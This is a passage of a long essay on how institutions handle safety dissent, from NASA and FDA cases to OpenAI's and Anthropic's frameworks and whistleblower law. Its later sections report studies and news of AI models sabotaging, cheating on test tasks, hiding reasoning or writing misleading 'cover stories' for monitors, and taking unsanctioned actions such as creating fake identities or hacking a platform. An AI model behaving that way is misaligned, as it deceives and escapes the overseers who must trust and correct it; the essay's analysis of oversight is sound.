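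The shuttle Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely 13 days later. The safe landing is very weak evidence that the two dissenters were wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that they had put the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 50 and Griffin had put it at 1 in 200. A safe flight was 98% likely on their estimate and 99.5% likely on his. Someone who thought the two estimates equally plausible before the launch should, after the landing, still give theirs a 49.6% chance of being the better one.

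Twenty-four shuttle flights had also ended safely before Challenger. If each had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row. A good way to judge Griffin's decision is to ask what he knew, what a delay would have achieved and whether he had understood the objection. He understood it far better than the managers in 1986 and 2003 understood the objections they faced. Engineers would also learn more about the ramps from film of when and where foam came off during the launch than from the landing.

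### A dissent against the agency's own leaders

In July 2025, current and former NASA employees made unusual use of the agency's dissent policy. In *The Voyager Declaration*, a letter to the acting Administrator, Sean Duffy, they objected to job losses, cancelled missions and other cuts across NASA. They also opposed any change to the technical authorities made for reasons other than safety. They cited the policy and called the letter a Formal Dissent.

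CNN's *In Scathing Letter, NASA Workers Rebuke ‘Rapid and Wasteful Changes’ at Agency* (2025) reports that executives told staff in June that they wanted to make the technical authorities more efficient. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut who signed the letter, thought some changes might be welcome because NASA may have become too cautious after Columbia, but he didn't trust the administration to make them carefully.

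Scientific American's *NASA Staff Rebuke White House Cuts in Rare Public Dissent* reported that the letter had 287 signatories, 156 of them anonymous. NASA's press secretary, Bethany Stevens, responded that the agency would never compromise on safety and would protect safety-critical jobs. She also attacked the signatories' website for promoting "radical, discriminatory DEI principles". Her press statement doesn't count as the written decision that the procedure calls for.

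The procedure probably could not have handled this letter. The policy covers institutional questions as well as technical ones, but the signatories took their objections to seven sets of policies directly to top leadership. Those who withheld their names also could not meet with managers to write a list of agreed facts. Much of the dispute was about government spending, which a president and Congress decide. The objection to weakening the technical authorities was much closer to the procedure's purpose.

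Congress later kept NASA's 2026 budget roughly level instead of making the 24.3% cut President Trump had proposed, according to *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies* (2026). Nothing suggests that the letter caused this. *They are going to be rejected again* (Wattles, 2026) reports that House Democratic staff accused NASA of having already begun some of the cuts, and that the new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, promised to follow the law.

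In May 2026, NASA announced that its associate administrator would also serve as chief engineer, and presented this as a way to strengthen independent engineering decisions (NASA, 2026). But under its dissent policy, engineering authority passes from the associate administrator to the chief engineer. If one person holds both jobs, an engineer who appeals has one fewer person who might agree with her.

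### Eteplirsen and a majority that lost

In a 2016 dispute at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over the drug eteplirsen, the person in charge disagreed with most of the experts. Eteplirsen is for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal inherited disease that destroys muscle, mostly in boys. Patients make almost none of the protein dystrophin, and the drug is supposed to help some of them make a shortened version of it.

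The FDA's reviewers recommended against approval, and Ellis Unger, who headed the office above them, agreed. The agency's outside advisers voted 7 to 6 that the evidence wasn't good enough even for accelerated approval. Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, wanted to approve the drug. She and Unger were both doctors with long experience of judging drugs, and the reviewers had studied this one in more detail than she had.

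The main study included only 12 boys, and all of them were taking the drug after the first 24 weeks. Researchers therefore had to compare them with patients outside the study to judge whether the drug slowed the disease. In muscle samples from a second trial, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks.

Accelerated approval allows the FDA to approve a drug based on a laboratory measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, provided the company runs further trials. Woodcock and Unger agreed that the drug produced a little dystrophin. Woodcock thought that even a small increase might help patients without a good alternative, while Unger thought this one was far too small. They disagreed partly about biology and partly about how much evidence "reasonably likely" requires.

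Unger appealed through the FDA's procedure for scientific disputes. A board of senior officials reviewed the case, and its chair, the acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, also thought the evidence was too weak. Commissioner Robert Califf, who had the final say, deferred to Woodcock's judgment and her authority to decide, and the FDA approved the drug in September 2016.

Most of the reviewers in this case agreed with the formal dissenter. If the sixth reviewer ran her company's safety programme, the five who disagreed with her would be filing the objections. A company that thinks of dissent only as one person against a majority may forget to protect a majority that disagrees with its boss. Califf's ruling also settled who should decide without showing who was right about the drug. The procedure did produce a public record of the argument, more detailed than most companies would have of an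 internal dispute.

By the end of 2025, later evidence somewhat favoured the reviewers but hadn't settled the question. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018. The FDA had asked the drug's maker, Sarepta, for results from a further trial by 2021, and the company missed the deadline. The trial compares higher doses with the approved one and has no placebo group, so if the higher doses do no better, that could mean either that all the doses work equally well or that none of them works.

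In November 2025, Sarepta reported that two of its other drugs, which work similarly on different mutations, hadn't beaten a placebo on the main measure in a larger trial. The company blamed pandemic disruption. The result is indirect evidence about eteplirsen, but the kind of evidence Unger had wanted before approval.

Even a clear failure wouldn't prove Woodcock made an unreasonable decision in 2016. She had to weigh the harm of denying dying children a drug that worked against the harm of letting a company sell their families an expensive drug that didn't. But a company that releases something on the condition that it will be tested properly later should set a date for the test and decide in advance what happens if the test is late. Otherwise the dissenters may wait years for the evidence their colleagues promised.

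### Why famous cases can't show how often dissenters are right

Stories about dissent usually feature someone like Boisjoly because warnings tend to become famous when disaster follows. Suppose engineers correctly warn managers that each of 200 launches has a 2% chance of disaster, and the managers launch every time. About four launches will end in disaster. Each disaster will lead to an inquiry that finds an engineer whom managers ignored, and hardly anyone will hear about the warnings before the other 196 launches.

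The engineers gave the correct probability every time. Someone who reads only the inquiries will mistakenly think that dissenters are always right, and someone who counts all 200 launches may mistakenly think that they are wrong 98% of the time.

Successful dissents also get little public attention. NASA told its staff in 2007 that it had many examples of dissents that had improved safety, but presidential commissions rarely investigate flights that end safely. Famous cases therefore leave out many dissenters who were wrong, as well as many who were right and persuaded their managers in time, and collecting more famous cases would not correct this bias.

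Knowing how a story ended also changes how people judge it. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had turned out. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to judge as if they didn't know it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient died than when he or she recovered.

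Marshall's director testified after the Challenger accident that he would have objected if he had known what the engineers thought. By then he knew that seven people had died. He may have been sincere, but nobody can check what he would have done the night before the launch.

Leon Ray's warnings show that whether a dissenter looks right can depend on when you judge him. He first called the shuttle's booster joint unacceptable in 1977, and the shuttle then made 24 flights without losing a crew. If NASA had retired it at the end of 1985, a historian might have cited Ray as an engineer who worried too much, even though the joint was just as dangerous.

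To learn how often its dissenters are right, an organisation must record every dissent when it is raised, including the ones that managers reject and that seem to come to nothing. The nuclear regulator's panel came closer to this than an accident inquiry can, because it reviewed every case filed over several years. The Challenger story gives the five reviewers no reason to think their colleague's 30% is more accurate than their 1%.

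## What AI companies' written rules do with dissent

If the sixth reviewer worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, she could bring her 30% figure to someone senior, but neither company's published rules would require anyone who rejected it to explain why in writing. The rules also include nothing like the nuclear regulator's non-concurrence, which holds up a document until someone has evaluated the objection.

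### How an objection reaches OpenAI's leadership

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and write a report on what the model can do, with any observations that affect how to read the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can ask for more research first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards, the remaining risk and any notable gaps in their information. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend changes.
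4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
5. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The sixth reviewer's best chance is probably the second step. The group can request almost any kind of extra research, so she only has to convince it that her test is worth running, not that the flaw exists. But she has no right to put her objection in either report or to address the group.

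She wouldn't be much more powerful as a member of the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints members for one-year terms, so a member who wants another term has some reason to avoid becoming known for objecting. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs and doesn't have to follow the majority. Even if five of six members were worried about a release, the group might not recommend against it. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

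OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the group and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The appendix on decision-making doesn't require the group to record a minority view. If five members favoured release and one didn't, the chief executive might read only that the group recommended it, much as Marshall's director heard only Thiokol's official answer. The dissenter has to rely on the chair being careful enough to mention the disagreement.

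The framework also leaves out many serious flaws. It mainly tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $1 billion flaw in the earlier calculations would be far below that threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, has a much lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and it adds manipulation and loss of control to the risks covered. When it published this framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said the older one was still the foundation of its approach.

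Under the newer document, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it writes down why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. This could help a dissenter. If the sixth reviewer thinks the flaw appears only in long conversations, the company could list a rise in long conversations as one of those conditions. Her objection would then stay on record with the decision, and someone could check later whether long conversations had increased. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform that record, but no one is obliged to include a lone reviewer's concern.

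### Changes at OpenAI during 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, when the company expected to update it before any model reached "Critical", the highest danger level. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. In September, its *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

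OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That wording is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every release the framework covers, although the post may also be describing smaller decisions that never needed the group's review.

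OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They could help a dissenter more than another seat on a committee would. The people who want to go ahead have to show that the risk is low, and the sixth reviewer only has to find a flaw in their argument, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe. Whether safety cases help her in practice depends on who at the company judges them and how strictly.

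OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that if the company's monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. But a researcher who reports a 30% chance of a severe flaw doesn't trigger a pause of any length. Stopping a training run for an afternoon is less disruptive than delaying a product, which justifies some of the difference, but a short automatic pause often wouldn't disrupt a release much either.

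### Raising a safety concern without accusing anyone

The Preparedness Framework invites employees to report possible violations and concerns about how the company implements it, and refers them to a separate policy. The linked version of that policy, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), gave breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy as its example for AI safety. It offered little to a researcher who thought her colleagues had followed every rule but reached the wrong answer.

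OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is much broader. Its AI safety concerns include any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, and its examples include weak safeguards and gaps in testing. OpenAI asks staff to use this route when discussion hasn't dealt with the concern, as is the case with persistent dissent.

The sixth reviewer could take her concern to the Compliance team or use the team's anonymous reporting line. Compliance would work with experts in the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It wouldn't try to establish whether the model has the flaw. Compliance can close the matter if it is satisfied with how the decision is being made or was made, or take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

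This would have been very useful before the Challenger launch, but not before STS-121, when NASA's Administrator already knew about the objections. The sixth reviewer's strongest argument to Compliance would be that nobody can have enough information until someone runs her test.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, welcomed the separate category for safety concerns but pointed out that the experts could come from inside or outside the company. In a small field, the obvious expert on the flaw the sixth reviewer raised might be one of the five colleagues who disagree with her. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest, but only in the part of the policy about misconduct.

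AIWI also praised the new deadlines, which include acknowledging a report within two business days and normally giving an update within 30 days. These, too, are in the misconduct part of the policy. Someone who raises a safety concern is notified once the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for that, even if the release she objects to is a week away.

The policy bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone, but exempts "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who finds the sixth reviewer too slow to accept decisions could say so in her appraisal and believe he was giving honest feedback. Under the nuclear regulator's rule, which is easier to enforce, filing a differing professional opinion may not count against an employee in an appraisal. Anonymous reporting won't protect the sixth reviewer much, because everyone at the review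 meetings knows who said 30%.

OpenAI says it has the policy because rigorous debate about AI is essential to making it safe. But it also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, sound reasons and a proper debate. If they did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That's true, and it may stop people from treating honest colleagues as wrongdoers. But the sixth reviewer could also conclude from it that she has done enough, as Boisjoly believed he had.

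### Internal feedback at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report and ask colleagues for feedback, particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Both then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it.

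After they approve the report, they send it and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. This is better for the sixth reviewer than OpenAI's framework, because the policy requires her criticism to reach the people who decide and the people who oversee them. It resembles the nuclear regulator's rule that an objection must accompany the document it concerns. However, Anthropic doesn't specify whether the recipients see her own words or a summary, and nobody has to reply.

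The board and the trust also normally receive her criticism after the company has made its decision, which is late if it has just approved something it can't reverse. They have to approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models create anyway.

Anthropic can also release a model between two Risk Reports. If the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks have already been analysed publicly, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis. The feedback procedure covers only the regular reports, so someone who objects to a release between them has to rely on whatever internal review the company holds for it.

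Anthropic has a partial remedy for its internal use of models. If it starts using a risky model internally between two reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given new information. These reports could gradually show whose warnings were right if they also reviewed the objections.

At least 200 employees receive the final Risk Report without redactions, and other staff with ordinary clearance get a version with few redactions. If the report left out the sixth reviewer's transcripts, any of those 200 who had seen the transcripts could notice. But the policy doesn't promise employees the feedback, so a colleague who shared the reviewer's worry might never find out about hers. The company might then miss a second independent concern.

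### When Anthropic needs an outside opinion

Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report meets two conditions:

- **It covers a "highly capable" model.** Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.
- **It is "significantly redacted".** The public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

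The trust can also request a review at any time, a power Anthropic (2026) added in April. Without such a request, the company can skip the review of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, as long as no model in the report can automate research on that scale. The second condition is easier to defend, since outsiders who can read nearly all of a report can criticise it without being invited to.

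The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. Anthropic asks them to state which of the report's main claims they reject and why, and to publish this within 30 days. They have to keep certain information confidential, but can otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

Anthropic therefore explicitly invites outsiders to disagree in public, while giving employees only the feedback stage. The sixth reviewer could ask the trust to commission a review, and an outside expert who independently reached 30% would greatly strengthen her case. But outside reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust, so they will usually give their verdict after the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic says it wants to finish these reviews earlier and may eventually require this.

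### If the decision followed the rules

Anthropic's formal reporting channel covers possible breaches of its scaling policy. Employees can report anonymously and choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member. In March, Anthropic published changes that let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation before they report it.

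These are the three formal routes at the two companies:

| Route | What it covers | What the reviewers have to decide | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Breaches of law or policy, and workplace dangers | Whether a breach happened | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update normally within 30 days |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | Any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | Whether the right people have enough information | Notice when the review ends |
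| Anthropic, noncompliance | Possible breaches of the scaling policy | Whether a breach happened | Prompt investigation, quarterly updates to the board |

None of these routes requires anyone to decide whether the sixth reviewer is right about the model, whereas the nuclear regulator's panels have to examine that kind of question.

At Anthropic, she could reasonably use the noncompliance channel if the Risk Report left out her most worrying transcripts, because the company has to document the evidence behind its risk assessment. She couldn't use it just because the report included them and concluded that the risk was low. Anthropic also hires outsiders to check about once a year that it followed its main procedures, but they don't judge whether its decisions were good.

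She may then be tempted to describe her disagreement as a violation, because violations get investigated. Her colleagues would have to defend their honesty instead of discussing the logs, and if the investigators found no breach, people might assume that her 30% figure was wrong too. A company that wants to hear honest disagreements needs a channel that doesn't require an accusation. OpenAI now has one, although its reviewers don't address the technical question.

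She can also criticise the company in public, within limits. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. That lets her say she thinks a model is dangerous, but it doesn't release her from any duty to keep the test results confidential. OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosures to the media as misconduct.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

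The frameworks that three other large developers published in 2025 contain even less about disagreement. At Google DeepMind, internal safety councils approve the plan for dealing with a model that approaches a dangerous capability. At Meta, a leadership team hears from reviewers in several fields, then approves the release, orders more tests or requires more safeguards. xAI lets employees report anonymously that it isn't following its framework, and promises to protect them from retaliation. None of the three explains what happens when a researcher accepts that a release follows the rules but still thinks it is unsafe.

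### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects some honest differences of judgment. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include all six reviewers. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company can't punish them for reporting if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

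The second ground applies even if nobody has broken a rule. The sixth reviewer doesn't have to be right or to have persuaded her colleagues, but she does need reasonable cause, so a transcript would help her much more than a hunch. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The $1 billion flaw in the earlier example would fall just short because the damage must exceed that amount.

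If she accepted the 1% estimate and objected only that the company shouldn't take a 1% risk, she would find it harder to argue that the danger was substantial, though she might still have a case if enough lives were at stake. An engineer in another department who came across the same transcript might not qualify under this part of the act, because assessing such risks isn't his job.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. OpenAI tells staff in its policy that they can report potentially catastrophic safety issues and breaches of the act to the Attorney General's hotline without telling the company first.

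European law mainly protects people who report breaches. The EU's whistleblower directive covers a wider group than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy extends protection to good-faith reports when it's unclear what the law requires or whether the company has complied. So the sixth reviewer can be protected even if she is wrong about the law, but she has to connect her objection to a legal duty. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so she could argue that the company hasn't done enough. If she thinks the company has met its legal duties but should still wait, the directive probably won't protect her.

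Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects people who go public in some cases. For example, it protects them if they had already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering disagreement itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture, and one of the code's examples is letting people challenge decisions about serious risks. None of these rules requires a company to take a challenge into account. A law against retaliation can protect the sixth reviewer's job, but the company can still release the model without answering her.

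### Why one person decides, and who objects

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the final decision with the chief executive, alone or with one colleague, for good reasons. Somebody has to decide when reviewers disagree, and it is easier to hold one named person responsible than a committee. Giving every reviewer a veto would hold back many sound models. A committee that could block a release by refusing to finish its work might also block an emergency shutdown. OpenAI's rule against filibustering lets the chief executive release or stop a model without waiting for advice.

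OpenAI adds that judging a safety concern often takes a lot of context, so the people closest to the work are usually the best people to discuss it with. That's a good reason to start with them, but it doesn't address dissent that persists after they have talked.

Anthropic also argues that caution by one company can backfire. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy commits it to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. On this argument, delay does harm beyond lost sales, which raises the earlier threshold, so Anthropic's chief executive could accept the sixth reviewer's 30% in full and still release the model. But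 people who want to release a model can nearly always point to a competitor, so the argument needs evidence about what that competitor is about to do.

Critics think the person with the final say has too much at stake. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They wanted staff to be able to take concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also said ordinary whistleblower protections weren't enough, because they focus on illegal activity and no law yet covered many of the risks. SB 53 and OpenAI's 2026 policy have since addressed part of that complaint.

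A chief executive still gains from a successful release, while the people harmed by a flaw may never have heard of the company. At OpenAI, the leadership also chooses the advisers who are supposed to correct for this incentive. The board can overrule the chief executive, but it can only use that power well if it knows about the disagreement. No rule requires anyone to tell the board that the Safety Advisory Group was split.

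Anthropic requires the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, so it already accepts that approval by two people isn't always enough. But it doesn't require the board and the trust to approve a release that its own safety reviewers oppose, even if all six do.

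## Safety disagreements inside AI companies from 2024 to 2026

AI companies rarely publish what their safety reviewers disagree about. The main exception is Anthropic, which since 2025 has asked qualified people for written critiques of its argument that a model posed little risk. Outsiders know about most other disputes only from resignations, social media posts and anonymous interviews, which contain much less evidence.

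### A risk report published with its reviews

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible. They defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress Testing team.

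Both groups of reviewers saw non-public evidence and accepted the conclusion. Bowman (2025) says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the internal team checked the facts, analysed many of the results itself and disagreed with some of the report's framing.

The main objection in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns Opus 4's written reasoning, the step-by-step notes it produces before answering. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide a complicated plan, because it would have to work the plan out in writing. METR thought the model might do simpler things, such as recognising a test, without writing them down. METR still considered this unlikely to make Opus 4 dangerous, because the model wasn't capable enough.

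METR also asked how much Anthropic's training had penalised models for writing down harmful thoughts. Under such penalties, a model may simply stop writing these thoughts down, which makes its written reasoning less useful as a warning. Anthropic first said the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues say the exercise also supported changes to the company's training that were meant to make its models' written reasoning more reliable.

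METR got this result by asking a factual question that someone at the company could look into, without having to convince anyone that Opus 4 was dangerous. The sixth reviewer could likewise ask about any fact that her colleagues are relying on but haven't checked.

Bowman and colleagues didn't accept every criticism. They thought that more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they chose to publish without waiting for consensus. In the report, Anthropic (2025) says that its authors didn't understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability, so the people who endorsed "very low" may have had quite different numbers in mind. Readers would have no way to tell if one meant 1 in 1,000 and another meant 1 in 50.

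### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR first reviewed a new sabotage report, and then a separate argument that the model wasn't close to automating scientific research. These are its results from all three reviews:

| Subject of the review | Did METR accept the conclusion? | Main disagreement that remained | Change in METR's list of issues after revisions |
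|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 (October 2025) | Yes | Whether the model could hide simple misaligned reasoning | Fell from 23 to 12 |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Yes | Whether the tests would catch a misaligned model, and how capable the model was | 8 removed |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | Yes, because of outside evidence | Whether a staff survey could rule out the danger | 2 removed |

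The numbers in the last column show that Anthropic responded to criticism, but not that it made its models safer. Some of the changes only made its argument clearer.

METR (2026) published two versions of its March review, one from before Anthropic revised its report and one from after, and told readers to rely on the earlier one. Publishing both is good practice because if a company fixes its report and publishes only the final version, readers can't see what the critics contributed.

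The sharpest disagreement is in METR's March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR rated this claim "Uncertain". It expected the model to recognise artificial test scenarios and knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught. In one set of long programming tasks, for instance, the model had cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs.

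Anthropic tested whether the model could complete a harmful side task without anyone noticing. It later told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR sensibly became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

In its May review, METR (2026) said that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests pointed the same way, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating an important field of research.

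That reasoning was fine in May, but most of the reassuring experience didn't exist when Anthropic released the model in February. A reviewer deciding on launch day might have read the same report and reasonably objected, and her colleagues couldn't have pointed to months of safe use in reply.

Safe use is also weaker evidence against a flaw that rarely shows up. Suppose the sixth reviewer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the flaw exists, and a real flaw would have a 50% chance of coming to light in the first two months. If nothing happens in that time, she should lower her estimate to about 18%. If a real flaw would have only a 5% chance of coming to light, she should still be at about 29%.

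The May review also corrected the reported result of the staff survey. Anthropic had said that none of the 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 met its threshold, but one had never directly answered. In March, METR had also written that all five employees who first gave worrying answers later changed them. It learned about the missing answer while preparing its next review. METR dropped the criticism from its updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

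The missing answer may not have been a dissent, since Anthropic said the employee was clearly answering a different question. But the company had reported the result as unanimous when it was not, and the first outside review missed the error.

These were disputes over evidence between people with comparable expertise, though METR's staff knew less about the company and more about some of the tests. None of the reviewers ended up in the sixth reviewer's position. METR labels an issue "critical" if it is serious enough to make METR reject a report's main conclusion, and it didn't use that label in any of the three reviews. The reviews therefore show that Anthropic can take criticism of its arguments, but not how it would respond to a qualified colleague who rejected the conclusion itself.

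Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the 2026 reviews, but it didn't. METR was free to say that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders might have noticed if a review had never appeared. In a later pilot with several companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR still warned that the pilot wasn't designed to hold the companies robustly to account.

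### Two researchers who left

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. He said his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

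This was mainly a dispute between a senior researcher and executives over priorities. Leike's posts didn't name a model he thought was too dangerous to release, so no test of a model could have settled it. Evidence still mattered indirectly, because if he expected dangerous systems sooner than Altman did, the same share of computing power would have looked much less adequate to him.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he apparently gave up money. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but little evidence of whether he was right.

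He and the company's leaders may have held similar views of the danger. Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian news article, relays figures that Axios collected in June 2025, including an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10–25% chance that AI would destroy humanity. If an employee and a chief executive both put the risk at 20%, any disagreement between them is about what to do. One may think that nobody should build a technology with that risk, while the other accepts the argument about less careful competitors.

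By then, Axios had also counted at least ten people who had left leading AI companies over such concerns. There is no matching count of people who had the same concerns and stayed, or who left and later decided they had been too worried.

Staff at several AI companies also organised in September 2026. A joint effort can help people who are afraid to speak alone, and outsiders could learn from it how many employees share a concern, which they badly need to know. That number would be more informative if the organisers asked each person for a private estimate before circulating a joint letter.

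### The dispute over unreleased models

In November 2026, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the broadest account so far of disagreement inside AI companies. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

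Her sources were making several different claims:

- **About current models.** They said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.
- **About the future.** One researcher said that if companies make models smarter than people, the models will be able to trick them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, and others didn't.
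- **About priorities.** Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

If anyone at the companies disputes the claim about hidden reasoning, the dispute is over evidence. Researchers can compare a model's notes with its actions, and outside reviewers could check their work. METR and Anthropic had a similar disagreement a year earlier about what a model could do without writing it down. The new claim is about other, more capable models and comes from anonymous sources, so it doesn't prove that METR was right about Opus 4. Anthropic had also predicted in its own report that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of its tests. Because both sides had put their views in writing, someone with access to the newer models could now check those views.

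The disagreement over whether to stop training is harder to classify. Researchers at both companies already had plenty of shared evidence of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. OpenAI's agents had also hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether better safeguards would be enough, which is partly a forecast and partly a judgment about acceptable risk.

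Executives have expressed similar worries in public. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and linked this to an essay by Amodei. Executives can share the researchers' worry and still disagree with them about this year's release.

The charge about profits is the hardest to assess. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the Axios story gave no response from executives to that allegation. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, which gives its leaders another reason to avoid delays. Employees who own shares have the same incentive, so the sources' willingness to speak up anyway counts slightly in their favour. But an incentive to release a model isn't evidence that releasing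 it was wrong.

### Keeping a model inside the company

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that Anthropic's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

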